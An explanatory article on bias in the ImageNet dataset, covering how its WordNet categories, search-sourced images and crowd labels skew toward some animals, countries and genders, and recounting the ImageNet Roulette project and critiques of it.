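# Dataset bias in ImageNet: how its categories, images and labels shape what image classifiers treat as ordinary

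## What ImageNet is and how a classifier learns from it

ImageNet is a collection of about 14.2 million photographs from the web, sorted under 21,841 English nouns and noun phrases. Computer scientists built it to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. Since 2012, a subset with 1,000 categories has been the main training set and benchmark for these programs. A classifier trained on ImageNet gets all its examples from these photographs and their names. What it learns therefore depends on which nouns were included, which pictures a search engine returned for each noun, and what the people checking the pictures agreed to call them. Researchers who examined those choices found that they favour some countries, households and people over others, which they call dataset bias.

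*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team at Princeton University was building the collection. The team took the categories from WordNet, an English lexical database begun in the 1980s that groups words into concepts and arranges the concepts by the relation "is a kind of". A husky is a kind of working dog, a working dog is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammal. Each concept in WordNet is called a synset, a set of synonyms with a definition, and each ImageNet category is one synset. For every synset, the team sent the synonyms to several image search engines, in English and in translation, and gathered more than 10,000 candidate images on average. Only about one search result in ten showed the right object, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the candidates with the definition and pick out the pictures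 that contained the object. A picture entered the collection once enough workers agreed on it.

In 2009 ImageNet held 3.2 million images under 5,247 synsets, and the team hoped to reach about 50 million images within two years. The version they released in the autumn of 2011 had 14.2 million.

### Two datasets under one name

People use the name ImageNet for both the full collection, ImageNet-21K, and a much smaller subset, ImageNet-1K. The subset comes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. The sizes below come from *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a study by members of the ImageNet team, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest.

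| | ImageNet-21K (Fall 2011) | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 21,841 | 1,000 |
| Images | about 14.2 million | about 1.43 million |
| Categories for people | 2,832 | 3 |
| Official division of the images | none | 1,281,167 for training, 50,000 for validation, 100,000 for testing |
| Main use | pretraining | training, and most published accuracy figures |

Many criticisms of ImageNet apply only to ImageNet-21K or only to ImageNet-1K. The slurs and insults that drew bad press are among the 2,832 person categories of ImageNet-21K. A model trained only on ImageNet-1K does not learn these categories. ImageNet-1K has three person categories (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), while the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 for dog breeds. Mistakes in the validation labels matter most in ImageNet-1K, because researchers use those labels to compute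 accuracy.

ImageNet-1K has few categories for people, but people appear in many of its images. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024), a history of the dataset, reports that 17% of the images in ImageNet-1K contain at least one face, and nearly all of these are labeled as an object or animal. Questions about who appears in the photographs therefore apply to both ImageNet-1K and the full ImageNet. The ImageNet team has released a version of the full dataset with most of the person categories removed and a version of ImageNet-1K with faces obscured.

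### AlexNet and the dataset's standing

ImageNet owes its influence largely to one contest entry. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto submitted a neural network that later became known as AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives its top-5 error rate as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (Top-5 error is the share of test images for which the correct label is missing from the classifier's five best guesses.)

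Most vision researchers at the time believed that a recognition system needed careful design by hand. AlexNet instead learned the values of its 60 million adjustable numbers from labelled pictures, which took five to six days on two graphics cards. Earlier labelled datasets had mostly held tens of thousands of images, too few to train a network of that size. AlexNet's three developers later called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient", and by their account the field switched to deep neural networks within a year or two. The contest also grew, with 24 teams entering in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined.

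Researchers still use ImageNet to compare classifiers, although its contest has ended. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, write that the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition is still top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1K, the share of images for which a model's first guess matches the recorded label. Two September 2026 papers proposing new network designs, *VisionHOPE* (2026) and *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026), both begin their experiments with it. The largest LiAuto-MindViT model beats its closest rival by 0.4 percentage points, or about 200 of the 50,000 validation images, a margin small enough for label quality to matter a good deal.

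### Scores, probabilities and loss

AlexNet receives a picture as 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue values of a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Eight layers of computation follow, each combining the numbers from earlier layers according to adjustable weights. The last layer produces a score z_k for every category k on the list, so a network for ImageNet-1K produces 1,000 scores. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

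p_k = exp(z_k) / sum_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all categories j. The exponential of any number is positive, and dividing each exponential by their total makes the probabilities add up to one.

The usual measure of how wrong the network is on a given picture is the loss −log p_y, where p_y is the probability it gives to the recorded label y. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images; AlexNet went through its 1.2 million images about 90 times. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_k, the score for category k, is p_k − 1 for the recorded label and p_k for every other category. Each step therefore pushes the recorded label's score up and all the other scores down, with the strongest downward push on the wrong categories to which the network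 gave the most probability.

Suppose the list held only ImageNet-1K's three person categories, and a trained network received two photographs, one of a scuba diver and one of a nurse on a hospital ward. The scores here are invented.

| Category | Diver: z | exp(z) | p | Nurse: z | exp(z) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scuba diver | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 | −6.5 | 0.0015 | 0.122 |
| baseball player | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 | −5.5 | 0.0041 | 0.331 |
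| bridegroom | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.547 |
| Total | | 58.32 | 1.000 | | 0.0123 | 1.000 |

With the label "scuba diver", the loss for the photograph of the diver is −log 0.936, or about 0.07. The formula treats whatever label is recorded as correct, so if the workers had labelled the same photograph "bridegroom", the loss would be about 4.07 and training would adjust the weights strongly towards that mistake.

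The nurse's photograph gets a low score for every category, but the classifier still returns "bridegroom" with a probability of 0.547 because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to each of the photograph's scores would leave all three probabilities unchanged, so weak evidence for every category can produce the same probabilities as strong evidence. The probabilities must sum to one across the listed categories, which don't include "none of these." A developer can have the program withhold its answer when the highest probability is low, but top-1 accuracy counts the first guess regardless of its probability.

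When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images, they found that 3.8% of them, about 1,900 pictures, show no object from any of the 1,000 categories. Each picture still has a label, and a classifier counts as correct when it predicts that label.

### Pretraining

Many systems that never output an ImageNet category are first trained on ImageNet, a step called pretraining. A hospital that wants to sort X-rays may have only a few thousand labelled examples, too few to train a large network from scratch. Its engineers can download a network pretrained on ImageNet and replace its final layer, which outputs 1,000 scores, with a new layer for their own categories. They then either train only the new layer or continue training the whole network, which is called full fine-tuning. AlexNet's winning entry already used pretraining. Five networks trained only on the contest images had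 an error of 16.4%, and adding two networks pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K reduced it to 15.3%.

Reusing pretrained networks is routine. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, cite uses in radiology, autonomous driving and the analysis of satellite images. According to the survey *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026), most systems that name several objects in one picture start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Every image experiment in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) uses a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, although the paper addresses a statistical question unrelated to the dataset. Luccioni and Crawford point out that nobody can say how far ImageNet has spread through commercial products, because companies don't have to disclose what they trained on.

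Experiments on whether ImageNet's biases transfer this way have given mixed results. Salman and colleagues start with a simple linear model, in which each new training example can change the weights only along the direction of that example's input. If there are fewer new examples than input dimensions, the weights stay the same along some directions, and the model keeps any sensitivity it had there. The team then tested for the effect in real networks, using the fact that a yellow disc pushes ImageNet models towards "tennis ball". They fine-tuned such models on CIFAR-10, a small dataset of ten everyday categories that includes no tennis balls, and pasted yellow discs onto the test pictures. The discs skewed the pretrained models' answers, both under full fine-tuning and with frozen layers, but had no such effect on models trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

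Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained one network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, to give it a strong gender bias, and pretrained others on attributes such as wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned each network to detect 11 further attributes, using 1,024 pictures per attribute. For seven of the 11, the network pretrained on gender ended up no more biased than the others. For the other four, including blond hair and bags under the eyes, it showed a wider gap in false positives between women and men. More fine-tuning data closed the gap, at around 512 pictures for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags. Changing the mix of pictures also helped. In one case, a modest change cut the bias almost in half while performance stayed the same.

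Much of the disagreement probably arises from whether layers were frozen during fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer. Salman and colleagues planted an artificial bias in ImageNet, then balanced the new data to counteract it. They too removed the bias when they retrained every layer, but could not fully remove it with frozen layers. Freezing layers saves computation but preserves more of ImageNet's biases. Correction also requires knowing which bias to look for, and few people fine-tuning a network for X-rays would test how it responds to an unrelated feature such as a yellow disc.

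Pretraining can also help disadvantaged groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found in tests on seven datasets that starting from ImageNet weights raised overall performance and harmed no subgroup. The worst-served groups benefited in particular, but the gap between groups did not consistently shrink.

### Three things called bias

The word "bias" has so far covered several problems, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

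Representation bias is a difference between the make-up of a dataset and that of the population or world it is used to represent. For example, Yang and colleagues summarise earlier audits which found that most ImageNet-1K images come from Europe and the United States. An auditor can establish this by counting images, without running a classifier.

Unequal accuracy means that a trained classifier makes more errors on pictures of some groups, places or households than on others. Measuring it requires test pictures from each group with reliable labels. Representation bias is a common cause, because a classifier has more trouble learning what appears rarely in its training data. Fine-tuning on other pictures can weaken this effect. Accuracy can also be low for a group with plenty of training pictures if the labels on those pictures are poor.

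A label in ImageNet can be demeaning because the category name is itself an insult, or stereotyped because the images filed under a harmless name are too narrow. Luccioni and Crawford found, for example, that "rapper" contains only images of Black men. More varied photographs would improve "rapper" but would not fix a slur, because a classifier trained on that category would still apply the slur to people, even if it reproduced every recorded label and was equally accurate for every group.

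## How the list of object categories was chosen and what it leaves out

The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet before looking for any photographs. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets, or sets of synonyms. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money have separate entries, each with its own definition and identifying number. All other noun synsets descend from "entity", but the hierarchy isn't a strict tree because a synset can have more than one parent.

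Deng and colleagues valued WordNet partly because it separates the different meanings of a word. They compared ImageNet with the pictures from the ESP game, an online game in which two players labelled an image by trying to type the same word. A player who typed "bank" could have meant a riverbank or a financial institution. Players also preferred moderately general words, such as "bird", to narrower ones like "sparrow" or broader ones like "vertebrate". WordNet gave the team many narrow terms, and by 2009 ImageNet had 147 categories of dog, more than any other image dataset they knew of.

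The team began with 12 branches of WordNet, among them mammals, birds, vehicles, furniture, tools and fruit. Mammals and birds made up 2,042, or 39%, of the synsets in the 2009 version, while musical instruments made up 164. The team planned to cover most of the 80,000 noun synsets, but the autumn 2011 version covered only about 27% of them. Some synsets have few pictures on the web, and others, such as "two-year-old horse", are hard to illustrate.

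Anything not listed in WordNet as an English noun could not become a category, however common it was in photographs. Translating the category names afterwards does not change this. Nielsen (2018), in *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata*, connected about a third of the 1,000 challenge categories to Wikidata, a multilingual database, and wrote a program that names in Danish whatever a camera is pointed at, such as "kaffekrus" for a coffee mug. But the program's network still sorts objects into the English categories, so an object with a Danish name and no WordNet entry would be given the name of something else.

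### Picking the 1,000 challenge categories

For the first contest, in 2010, the organisers chose synsets at random from those then in ImageNet and removed by hand any that seemed too obscure. They also required that no category be an ancestor of another, so "dog" could not appear alongside a breed of dog. Random selection tends to keep the proportions of its source, so the branches that the team had filled first were probably overrepresented.

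*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* gives different reasons for two later revisions. In 2011 the contest added the task of locating an object in the picture, and the organisers changed 321 categories. They removed "New Zealand beach", for example, because it is hard to draw a box around a beach. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120 by their count. This list was the one used when AlexNet won the contest, and it has not changed since.

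The resulting list looks odd. It has 42 breeds of dog and 10 kinds of insect alphabetically between "abacus" and "Eskimo dog", but a single category, "ant", covers all ants. There are three categories for babies' beds (bassinet, cradle and crib). The same stretch includes "cowboy boot", "cowboy hat" and "bolo tie", though also "abaya". It has "cassette player", "CD player" and "dial telephone" but no drone. The list has been frozen since 2012, so no categories have been added for newer objects.

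People do not ordinarily divide the world like this, as the organisers learned when they tested themselves against GoogLeNet, a neural network from 2014. One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, choosing up to five categories for each. The annotator's error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for the network. About 37% of the annotator's errors involved fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, compared with only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Another 24% of the annotator's errors occurred because the annotator had not realised the right category was on the list.

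Some categories have definitions that do not fit their pictures. Nielsen found that "cup" in ImageNet-1K is WordNet's sixth sense of the word, a kind of punch, although the pictures mostly show coffee cups. "Sunglass" is defined as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but its pictures show protective eyewear, and ImageNet has a separate category for "sunglasses". "Spider web" is defined as something that resembles a spider's web, but the category contains real webs. WordNet's separation of meanings was supposed to prevent such mix-ups, but it evidently did not help much when a search engine received only the word and workers accepted the usual meaning.

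A classifier learns from the pictures, so a wrong definition does no harm by itself, but two categories with nearly the same pictures leave the classifier no good way to choose between them. Wrong definitions also matter when researchers use the hierarchy for purposes other than training a classifier. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes automatically giving each ImageNet image extra labels by checking which of 55 broad concepts, such as plant, tool and vehicle, lie above its category in WordNet. If "drink" were among the concepts, a method like this would label ImageNet's coffee cups as drinks.

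### An audit of the wild animals

Animals are a good test of the list because biologists have their own classification to compare it with. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) examined the 269 ImageNet-1K categories of living wild animals, excluding 127 domestic breeds and two extinct animals, the trilobite and the triceratops. No wildlife experts had helped create the dataset, so the researchers recruited 20, each with at least graduate training in the relevant group of animals.

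The experts first judged whether each category clearly defined a species or group of species, and whether it overlapped with another category. They then checked the labels of all 13,450 validation images in these categories, 50 for each. Two or three experts worked independently on most groups of animals, and the majority answer counted. Ties kept the existing label. One set of birds had only one annotator. Agreement was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

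The label was wrong for 12.3% of the images, or about 1,650 pictures, which is 3.3% of the whole ImageNet-1K validation set. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 categories at least half of the images were wrong. The original labelers were not specialists, but several of the worst cases also involve the name of the category. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means any young fox, and 92% of the images in that category show the young of other species. "Goldfinch" refers to a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its images are wrong, and most of those show the American goldfinch. Nearly all the images labeled "black-footed ferret", an endangered and nocturnal animal, show pet ferrets indoors.

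Finer categories are harder for untrained labellers to apply. Categories for a single species had an error rate of 15.5%, compared with 9.2% for categories covering several species.

The experts found 11.5% of the categories unclear. One combines "hognose snake", "puff adder" and "sand viper", although a hognose snake and a sand viper are different species. They also found that 11.9% overlapped with another category. The list includes both "meerkat" and "mongoose", although a meerkat is a type of mongoose, and both "African elephant" and "tusker", although most tuskers are African elephants. Luccioni and Rolnick consider this a direct breach of the organisers' rule against overlap. But the rule as written only forbids one category to be an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy. Two categories on separate branches can describe the same animal without breaking it, so the organisers could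 not have caught every overlap by checking WordNet alone.

The choice of species leans heavily towards the United States and Europe. Of some sixty species of eagle, the list includes only the bald eagle, the national bird of the United States. Of the 25 categories that name a single bird species, 60% are for species found in the United States and 48% for species found in Europe (some are found in both), compared with 8.4% and 5.0% of the world's bird species. A random draw of 25 bird species would be expected to include about two found in the United States, and the list has 15. The audit has no equivalent comparison for other groups of animals.

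Broad categories have this problem too, because the images in them can be unrepresentative. All the images under "jay" show jays, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 species. Across the 32 bird categories that cover several species, an average of 52% of the images show birds found in the United States. Some categories also show a narrow range of settings. In five categories of fish, including the tench and the sturgeon, 61.6% of the images include people, often holding up the catch.

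The list covers mammals far more thoroughly than insects. It has 93 categories for wild mammals, about one for every 65 known species, and 27 for insects, one for every 37,000. Only one insect category, the monarch butterfly, names a single species. Whether this is a bias depends on what the list is compared with. Mammals are heavily overrepresented relative to their number of species, but a photographer is more likely to aim at a fox than at any given beetle. Luccioni and Rolnick argue that the selection matches neither the balance of species nor the animals people most often see, and instead favours those that are well known or culturally important in the United States and Europe. Their figures support the claim about species better than the claim about sightings, since they did not measure how often people see each animal.

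### Measuring a hierarchy without its pictures

Researchers can also look for bias in a set of categories without examining any images. *Quantifying Bias in Hierarchical Category Systems* (Warburton, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) develops three measures for comparing two groups of categories. Count bias is a difference in how many categories each group has, level bias is a difference in how near the top of the hierarchy those categories are, and descendant bias is a difference in how finely the hierarchy divides each group. The study mainly covers the Dewey Decimal and Library of Congress classifications, with a short test on WordNet, and did not measure ImageNet.

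Descendant bias works as follows:

1. Choose two groups, such as western and non-western religions, and tag each category that clearly belongs to one of them.
2. Go down each branch from the top and stop at the first tagged category. This is a starting category.
3. For each starting category s, count d(s), the number of categories anywhere beneath it.
4. Average the counts within each group. With n starting categories in a group, the average is D = (1/n) × sum of d(s). The difference between the two values of D is the descendant bias.
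5. Shuffle the tags among the starting categories 10,000 times and recompute the difference each time. If shuffled tags rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

| Hierarchy | Group | Starting categories | Average number of descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey Decimal, religion | western | 9 | 196.7 |
| | non-western | 11 | 22.5 |
| Library of Congress, religion | western | 8 | 44.5 |
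| | non-western | 7 | 23.3 |
| WordNet, mammals | domestic | 19 | 20.00 |
| | wild | 309 | 0.13 |

For religion in the Dewey system, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a difference that large. In the Library of Congress system, 44% did, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Dewey's history categories show why the last step is needed. They have an even wider gap, 231.0 descendants against 51.9, but it depends largely on one enormous starting category, for North America, and 62% of shuffles produced a larger gap.

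Libraries hold more books about western religions, but that cannot fully explain why Dewey's religion section divides those religions into more categories. Warburton and colleagues tested this explanation with 3.32 million books from academic libraries in Ohio. In the religion section, the average non-western category held 1.10% of the books, while the average western category held 0.17%.

For the WordNet test, the team collected the names of 28 domestic and 5,559 wild mammal species from Wikipedia and found synsets for 19 of the domestic species and 309 of the wild ones. Most of the wild species had no synsets below them. Counting the species and everything below them, WordNet has 398 synsets for domestic mammals and 344 for wild ones, although domestic animals make up less than 1% of mammal species. Both groups are at almost the same depth, about 14 steps below "entity", so there is hardly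 any level bias. ImageNet therefore has so many dog categories both because WordNet already divided domestic animals finely and because the contest organisers deliberately added 90 breeds.

Descendant bias cannot be computed in the same way for ImageNet-1K, because no category in the list can be an ancestor of another. Count bias can still be computed, but the result depends on what an unbiased list would contain. Warburton and colleagues assume that both groups deserve roughly equal space, though they accept that this is not always right. A preference for domestic animals may help people talk about the animals they live with. They also note that among the Aguaruna Jivaro of South America, women have much finer categories than men for manioc, a root crop, in line with how the two divide their work. WordNet's many words for dogs are similarly reasonable as a record of English vocabulary, but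 they are harder to justify as a sample of what a general image classifier should recognise.

### Gender and the unmarked default

In *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet*, McCrae, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe changes to how a free, open-source continuation of WordNet defines words for people. In the older version, a "horseman" was "a man skilled in equitation", a "horsewoman" was "a woman horseman", and a "researcher" was a scientist who devotes "himself" to research. The team found 181 definitions or uses that paired a male pronoun with a noun that could refer to either sex, and two that used a female pronoun, for a shopper and a teacher.

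The hierarchy had the same slant. "Policeman" shared a synset with "police officer", and "policewoman" sat beneath it, which implied that every policewoman was a kind of policeman. The team gave "policeman" its own synset next to "policewoman" and kept "police officer" as the neutral term above both. This also suits languages such as German, which has separate nouns, "Polizist" and "Polizistin". In all, they added 317 synsets and changed the definitions or relations of more than 400 others. Some changes added a missing link, so that "actress" now comes under "woman" as well as "actor", and others replaced the generic "he" with "they".

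The team had less success with the named individuals in the database. The 2024 release lists 6,778 names for men and 845 for women, counting variants of the same person's name. The team could not change this because of a freeze on adding or removing proper nouns, and it points out that women were historically kept out of many of the roles that make people famous. Its scheme also treats gender as binary.

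None of these repairs changed ImageNet, which uses the older WordNet 3.0. The effect on ImageNet-1K is probably slight, since it has only three categories for people. But one of them is "bridegroom", and there is no "bride". ImageNet-21K took thousands of person categories from this part of WordNet. McCrae and colleagues studied words and definitions, so their work does not show how much of the slant a classifier would learn.

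A list of categories can also imply a default by what it omits. If a catalogue has "scientists" and "women scientists" but no "male scientists", a reader may take "scientists" to mean men. Linguists call the category with the extra word "marked". In *Scientists & Women Scientists*, Warburton, Kemp and Frermann (2025) looked for marked categories in English Wikipedia and in the Library of Congress Subject Headings, which librarians use to describe what books are about. They collected 2,668 gendered headings from the Library of Congress and almost 16,000 categories from Wikipedia, then checked whether each had a counterpart for the other sex.

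Most of the library headings existed only for women. Wikipedia had the same tendency overall, but less strongly. One possible explanation is that people mark whatever is unusual, as with "male nurse". The team found some support for this. People's estimates of the share of women in a job predicted which sex got the extra word better than the actual share did. But this explanation cannot account for headings for nationalities. There are about as many Canadian women as Canadian men, and the library system still tended to mark only the women.

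Wikipedia's nationality and ethnicity categories became nearly balanced after 2012, while the library headings showed no overall change between 1990 and 2019, despite 1,960 new gendered entries. The difference may come from how easily people can edit the two systems. Although separate headings can slight women, many of them date from the 1970s and helped readers find subjects that catalogues had neglected. The study covers neither WordNet nor pictures, but the same mechanism would apply to an image dataset with separate categories for "policewoman" and "police officer", where putting pictures of women in the first would make the second more male.

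### The benchmark defence

ImageNet-1K was built as a research benchmark so that its organisers could compare algorithms on the same task from one year to the next. A fixed list of categories served that purpose even if its contents were somewhat arbitrary and, like any finite list, left things out. Dog breeds were a sensible addition because they are hard to tell apart. When the organisers reviewed the main criticisms of their first five years, they listed complaints that the objects were too large and central, that some labels were wrong and that the rules on outside data were too strict, but none about the range of categories.

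This is a fair answer to the complaint that some particular animal or object is missing, but it does not excuse overlapping categories, which make a benchmark worse at measuring performance. The ImageNet team also had more than a benchmark in mind. Deng and colleagues wrote that ImageNet aimed for "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and engineers have since used it to pretrain systems for many other purposes, including wildlife recognition.

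The list also affects the benchmark score. Every category has 50 validation images, so each counts equally towards top-1 accuracy. The 120 dog breeds make up 12% of the score, all wild insects 2.7% and the three categories for people 0.3%. A model could gain as much as LiAuto-MindViT's lead over its closest rival by classifying one more in every thirty dog pictures correctly, with no improvement on anything else.

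## Categories for people: offensive labels and labels no photograph can show

In the autumn 2011 version of ImageNet-21K, the 2,832 categories under "person" held 1,177,284 photographs, about 8.3% of the collection. These categories include "welder", "nurse" and "beekeeper", but also nationalities, religions, family relations, slurs and judgements of character such as "loser". The ImageNet team filled all of them with pictures from the web, as it did for "husky" and "coffee mug". Some of the labels are insulting to the people in the photographs, and many inoffensive ones describe something a photograph cannot show, such as being a vegetarian or a policyholder.

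### How insults became image categories

The psychologists and linguists who made WordNet were recording words and their meanings. Dictionary makers generally include offensive words on purpose. Oxford Languages, the publisher of the Oxford dictionaries, argues that people should be able to look up such words because they may not otherwise realise the words are offensive. A dictionary entry for a slur describes the word, but when the ImageNet team filed photographs under WordNet's entries for slurs, they applied those slurs to the people pictured.

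In 2009, according to Yang and colleagues, the ImageNet team removed every synset whose definition was explicitly marked "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This caught only the words that WordNet's editors had marked, and ordinary insults often have no mark because their definitions make the insult plain. WordNet defines "traitor", for example, as "someone who betrays his country by committing treason", which contains none of the four words, though few people would want the label on their photograph. Some of the remaining synsets also listed an offensive synonym beside a harmless one.

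The later steps offered little chance to catch categories the filter had missed, because workers could reject a picture of a "loser" but not the category itself. Barber (2019) reported in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* that the team later blamed the size of the task, which involved 50,000 workers and 160 million candidate images. That explains bad images better than bad categories, because one person could read 2,832 category names in a few days. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, gave Barber a more plausible explanation, which was that researchers at the time were concentrating on getting object recognition to work at all and few thought about its social effects.

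### Crawford and Paglen's argument

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Trevor Paglen, an artist, made the best-known attack on these categories in *Excavating AI*, an essay published online in September 2019. They argue that political judgements enter at every layer of a training set: the hierarchy, the individual categories and the labelled images.

ImageNet's hierarchy divided "adult body" into male and female bodies only, and it placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which was itself under "sensualist". Concrete and abstract nouns, descriptions and judgements were all categories of the same kind, so "hypocrite" had the same status as "apple". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's face does not show the difference. Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane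 seat labelled "snob", and a man eating a sandwich labelled "selfish person".

In "Excavating AI", Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen conclude that ImageNet rests on the assumption that members of a category share a visible essence. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, which nineteenth-century criminologists used to identify supposed born criminals. They argue that deleting the offensive words or balancing the skin tones would not solve the problem, since there is no neutral way to sort people.

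The examples are hard to defend, since a photograph of a sleeping woman contains no evidence that she is a snob, whoever labels it. But Crawford and Paglen picked them by hand and don't estimate how many of the 1.2 million labels are as bad. Training also doesn't require anyone to believe that snobs share an essence. The network is trained to find any pattern that separates the pictures labelled "snob" from the rest, and it may find none. Assuming that snobs share an essence does harm later, when someone runs the classifier on a new face and treats the output as information about that person.

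Not all categories for people are as hard to show in a photograph as "snob". A picture of a trumpeter, for example, usually has a trumpet in it. Crawford and Paglen accept that labels lie on a spectrum, but argue that the choice of pictures skews even the innocuous ones by gender, race, age and disability. An auditor can check a given category for this skew, unlike for snobbery, by counting the people in its pictures.

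### What ImageNet Roulette did with a face

As a demonstration, Crawford and Paglen also trained a network on the person categories alone and put it on a website, ImageNet Roulette, where anyone could upload a photograph. They left out proper nouns, and Barber puts the number of categories at 2,395. The software used Caffe, an open-source toolkit for neural networks.

A separate program looked for faces in each photograph the site received and sent any it found to the classifier. If it found none, it sent the whole photograph. The site then returned the photograph with a box around each face and the name of a category.

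This design was bound to produce strange answers. Every category was a kind of person, and most had nothing to do with facial features. A softmax always ranks one category highest, and Crawford and Paglen describe no option for withholding an answer. If they trained the network on whole photographs, as their description suggests, then cropping to the face also removed the clothes, tools and surroundings that might have distinguished a welder from a beekeeper. As a result, the answers were unstable. The site once called Barber a psycholinguist and another time "a person of no influence". The reporter for Axios' *The world through AI's eye* got "beard" for one photograph and "Bedouin" for another.

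Some of the answers were racist. Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African American man, uploaded a smiling photograph and got "wrongdoer" and "offender", according to a New York Times report reprinted in The New Daily as *'Nerd', 'non-smoker', 'wrongdoer'* (2019). Fortune (2019) found that other people with darker skin had received "convict" and "first offender". Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, quotes a user who got only racial labels, whatever picture he uploaded. She contrasts such cases with the wrong but harmless job titles that white users received, such as "flight attendant".

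At its busiest the site produced more than 100,000 labels an hour, but the press saw only those that people chose to post. These posts show that the classifier gave such answers, but none of the reports compares how often Black and white users received insults. The racial labels are different because ImageNet had categories called "Black", "Black African" and "White", and a network trained on them will sort people by race even when it works as intended.

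Axios reported that some AI experts complained the site gave a false impression of ImageNet, since people mostly use the dataset to recognise objects. The ImageNet team also pointed out that researchers seldom used the person images. A model trained only on ImageNet-1K, which has three person categories, could not have called Kima a wrongdoer. *Excavating AI* wrongly states that this subset had no person categories, which hardly helps its argument.

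However, the two AlexNet networks pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K did learn from the person categories. Replacing the final layer of such a network discards the category names, but the earlier layers may keep what they learned from those pictures. Roulette did not test whether this affects later tasks. It showed that an ordinary network would learn the insults if someone trained it on them, and that the data to do so had been on a public website for ten years.

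Crawford and Paglen took the site down after 27 September 2019, saying it had achieved its aims. Paglen writes in *ImageNet Roulette* that it now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries.

### Lyons's criticism of the exhibitions

Roulette was part of a larger project that included *Training Humans*, an exhibition at the Fondazione Prada's gallery in Milan. The exhibition showed photographs from several face datasets, including more than a hundred from JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression). Michael Lyons of Ritsumeikan University, one of JAFFE's three creators, had not given permission to use them.

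Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, declares this interest and then makes two main complaints, the first about consent. The ten women in JAFFE had volunteered and agreed that their photographs could be used in non-commercial scientific research. The Fondazione Prada maintained that the exhibition met those terms. Lyons replies that the gallery sold tickets and a catalogue, and that a second exhibition, *Making Faces*, was part of a Prada event during the Paris couture shows. Crawford had said in an interview that anyone who recognised their own face could have it removed, but Lyons argues that consent means nothing unless it is given beforehand. He found that Getty Images was selling a photograph that showed one of the women, who was shocked when he told her. Crawford and Paglen had blanked out the faces in the ImageNet pictures they reproduced, but their essay's website used a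 JAFFE volunteer's face as its icon.

Lyons's second complaint is that the essay misdescribes JAFFE, its introductory example of a training set. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and that it relied on the assumption of a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true feelings. Lyons (2021) answers each claim in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*. His team took the photographs in 1996 to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception. Sixty Japanese women rated each picture from one to five on six words for expressions, and the dataset comes with a written warning that every expression is a mixture.

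The journal *AI & Society* published a version of the essay, Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2021), in June 2021. According to Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), the journal's editor removed a figure that November because of concerns about copyright and consent, and cut the sentence about JAFFE's purpose. Lyons was evidently right on at least some points, but JAFFE did become a training set, and Lyons co-wrote the first study to use it as one.

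His ratings even lend some support to the essay's broader theme. The highest-rated word matched the emotion the volunteer had tried to express for 97% of the sad poses but only 25% of the fearful ones. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans saw anger in one of the angry poses. People can disagree about what a face expresses even when the person in the picture was told which emotion to show.

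None of this justifies ImageNet's person categories. Lyons sympathizes with the project's aims, and his objection about consent applies even more strongly to ImageNet. The JAFFE women had at least given some form of consent, whereas the ImageNet team took people's holiday photographs and selfies from the web without asking.

### The ImageNet team's own review

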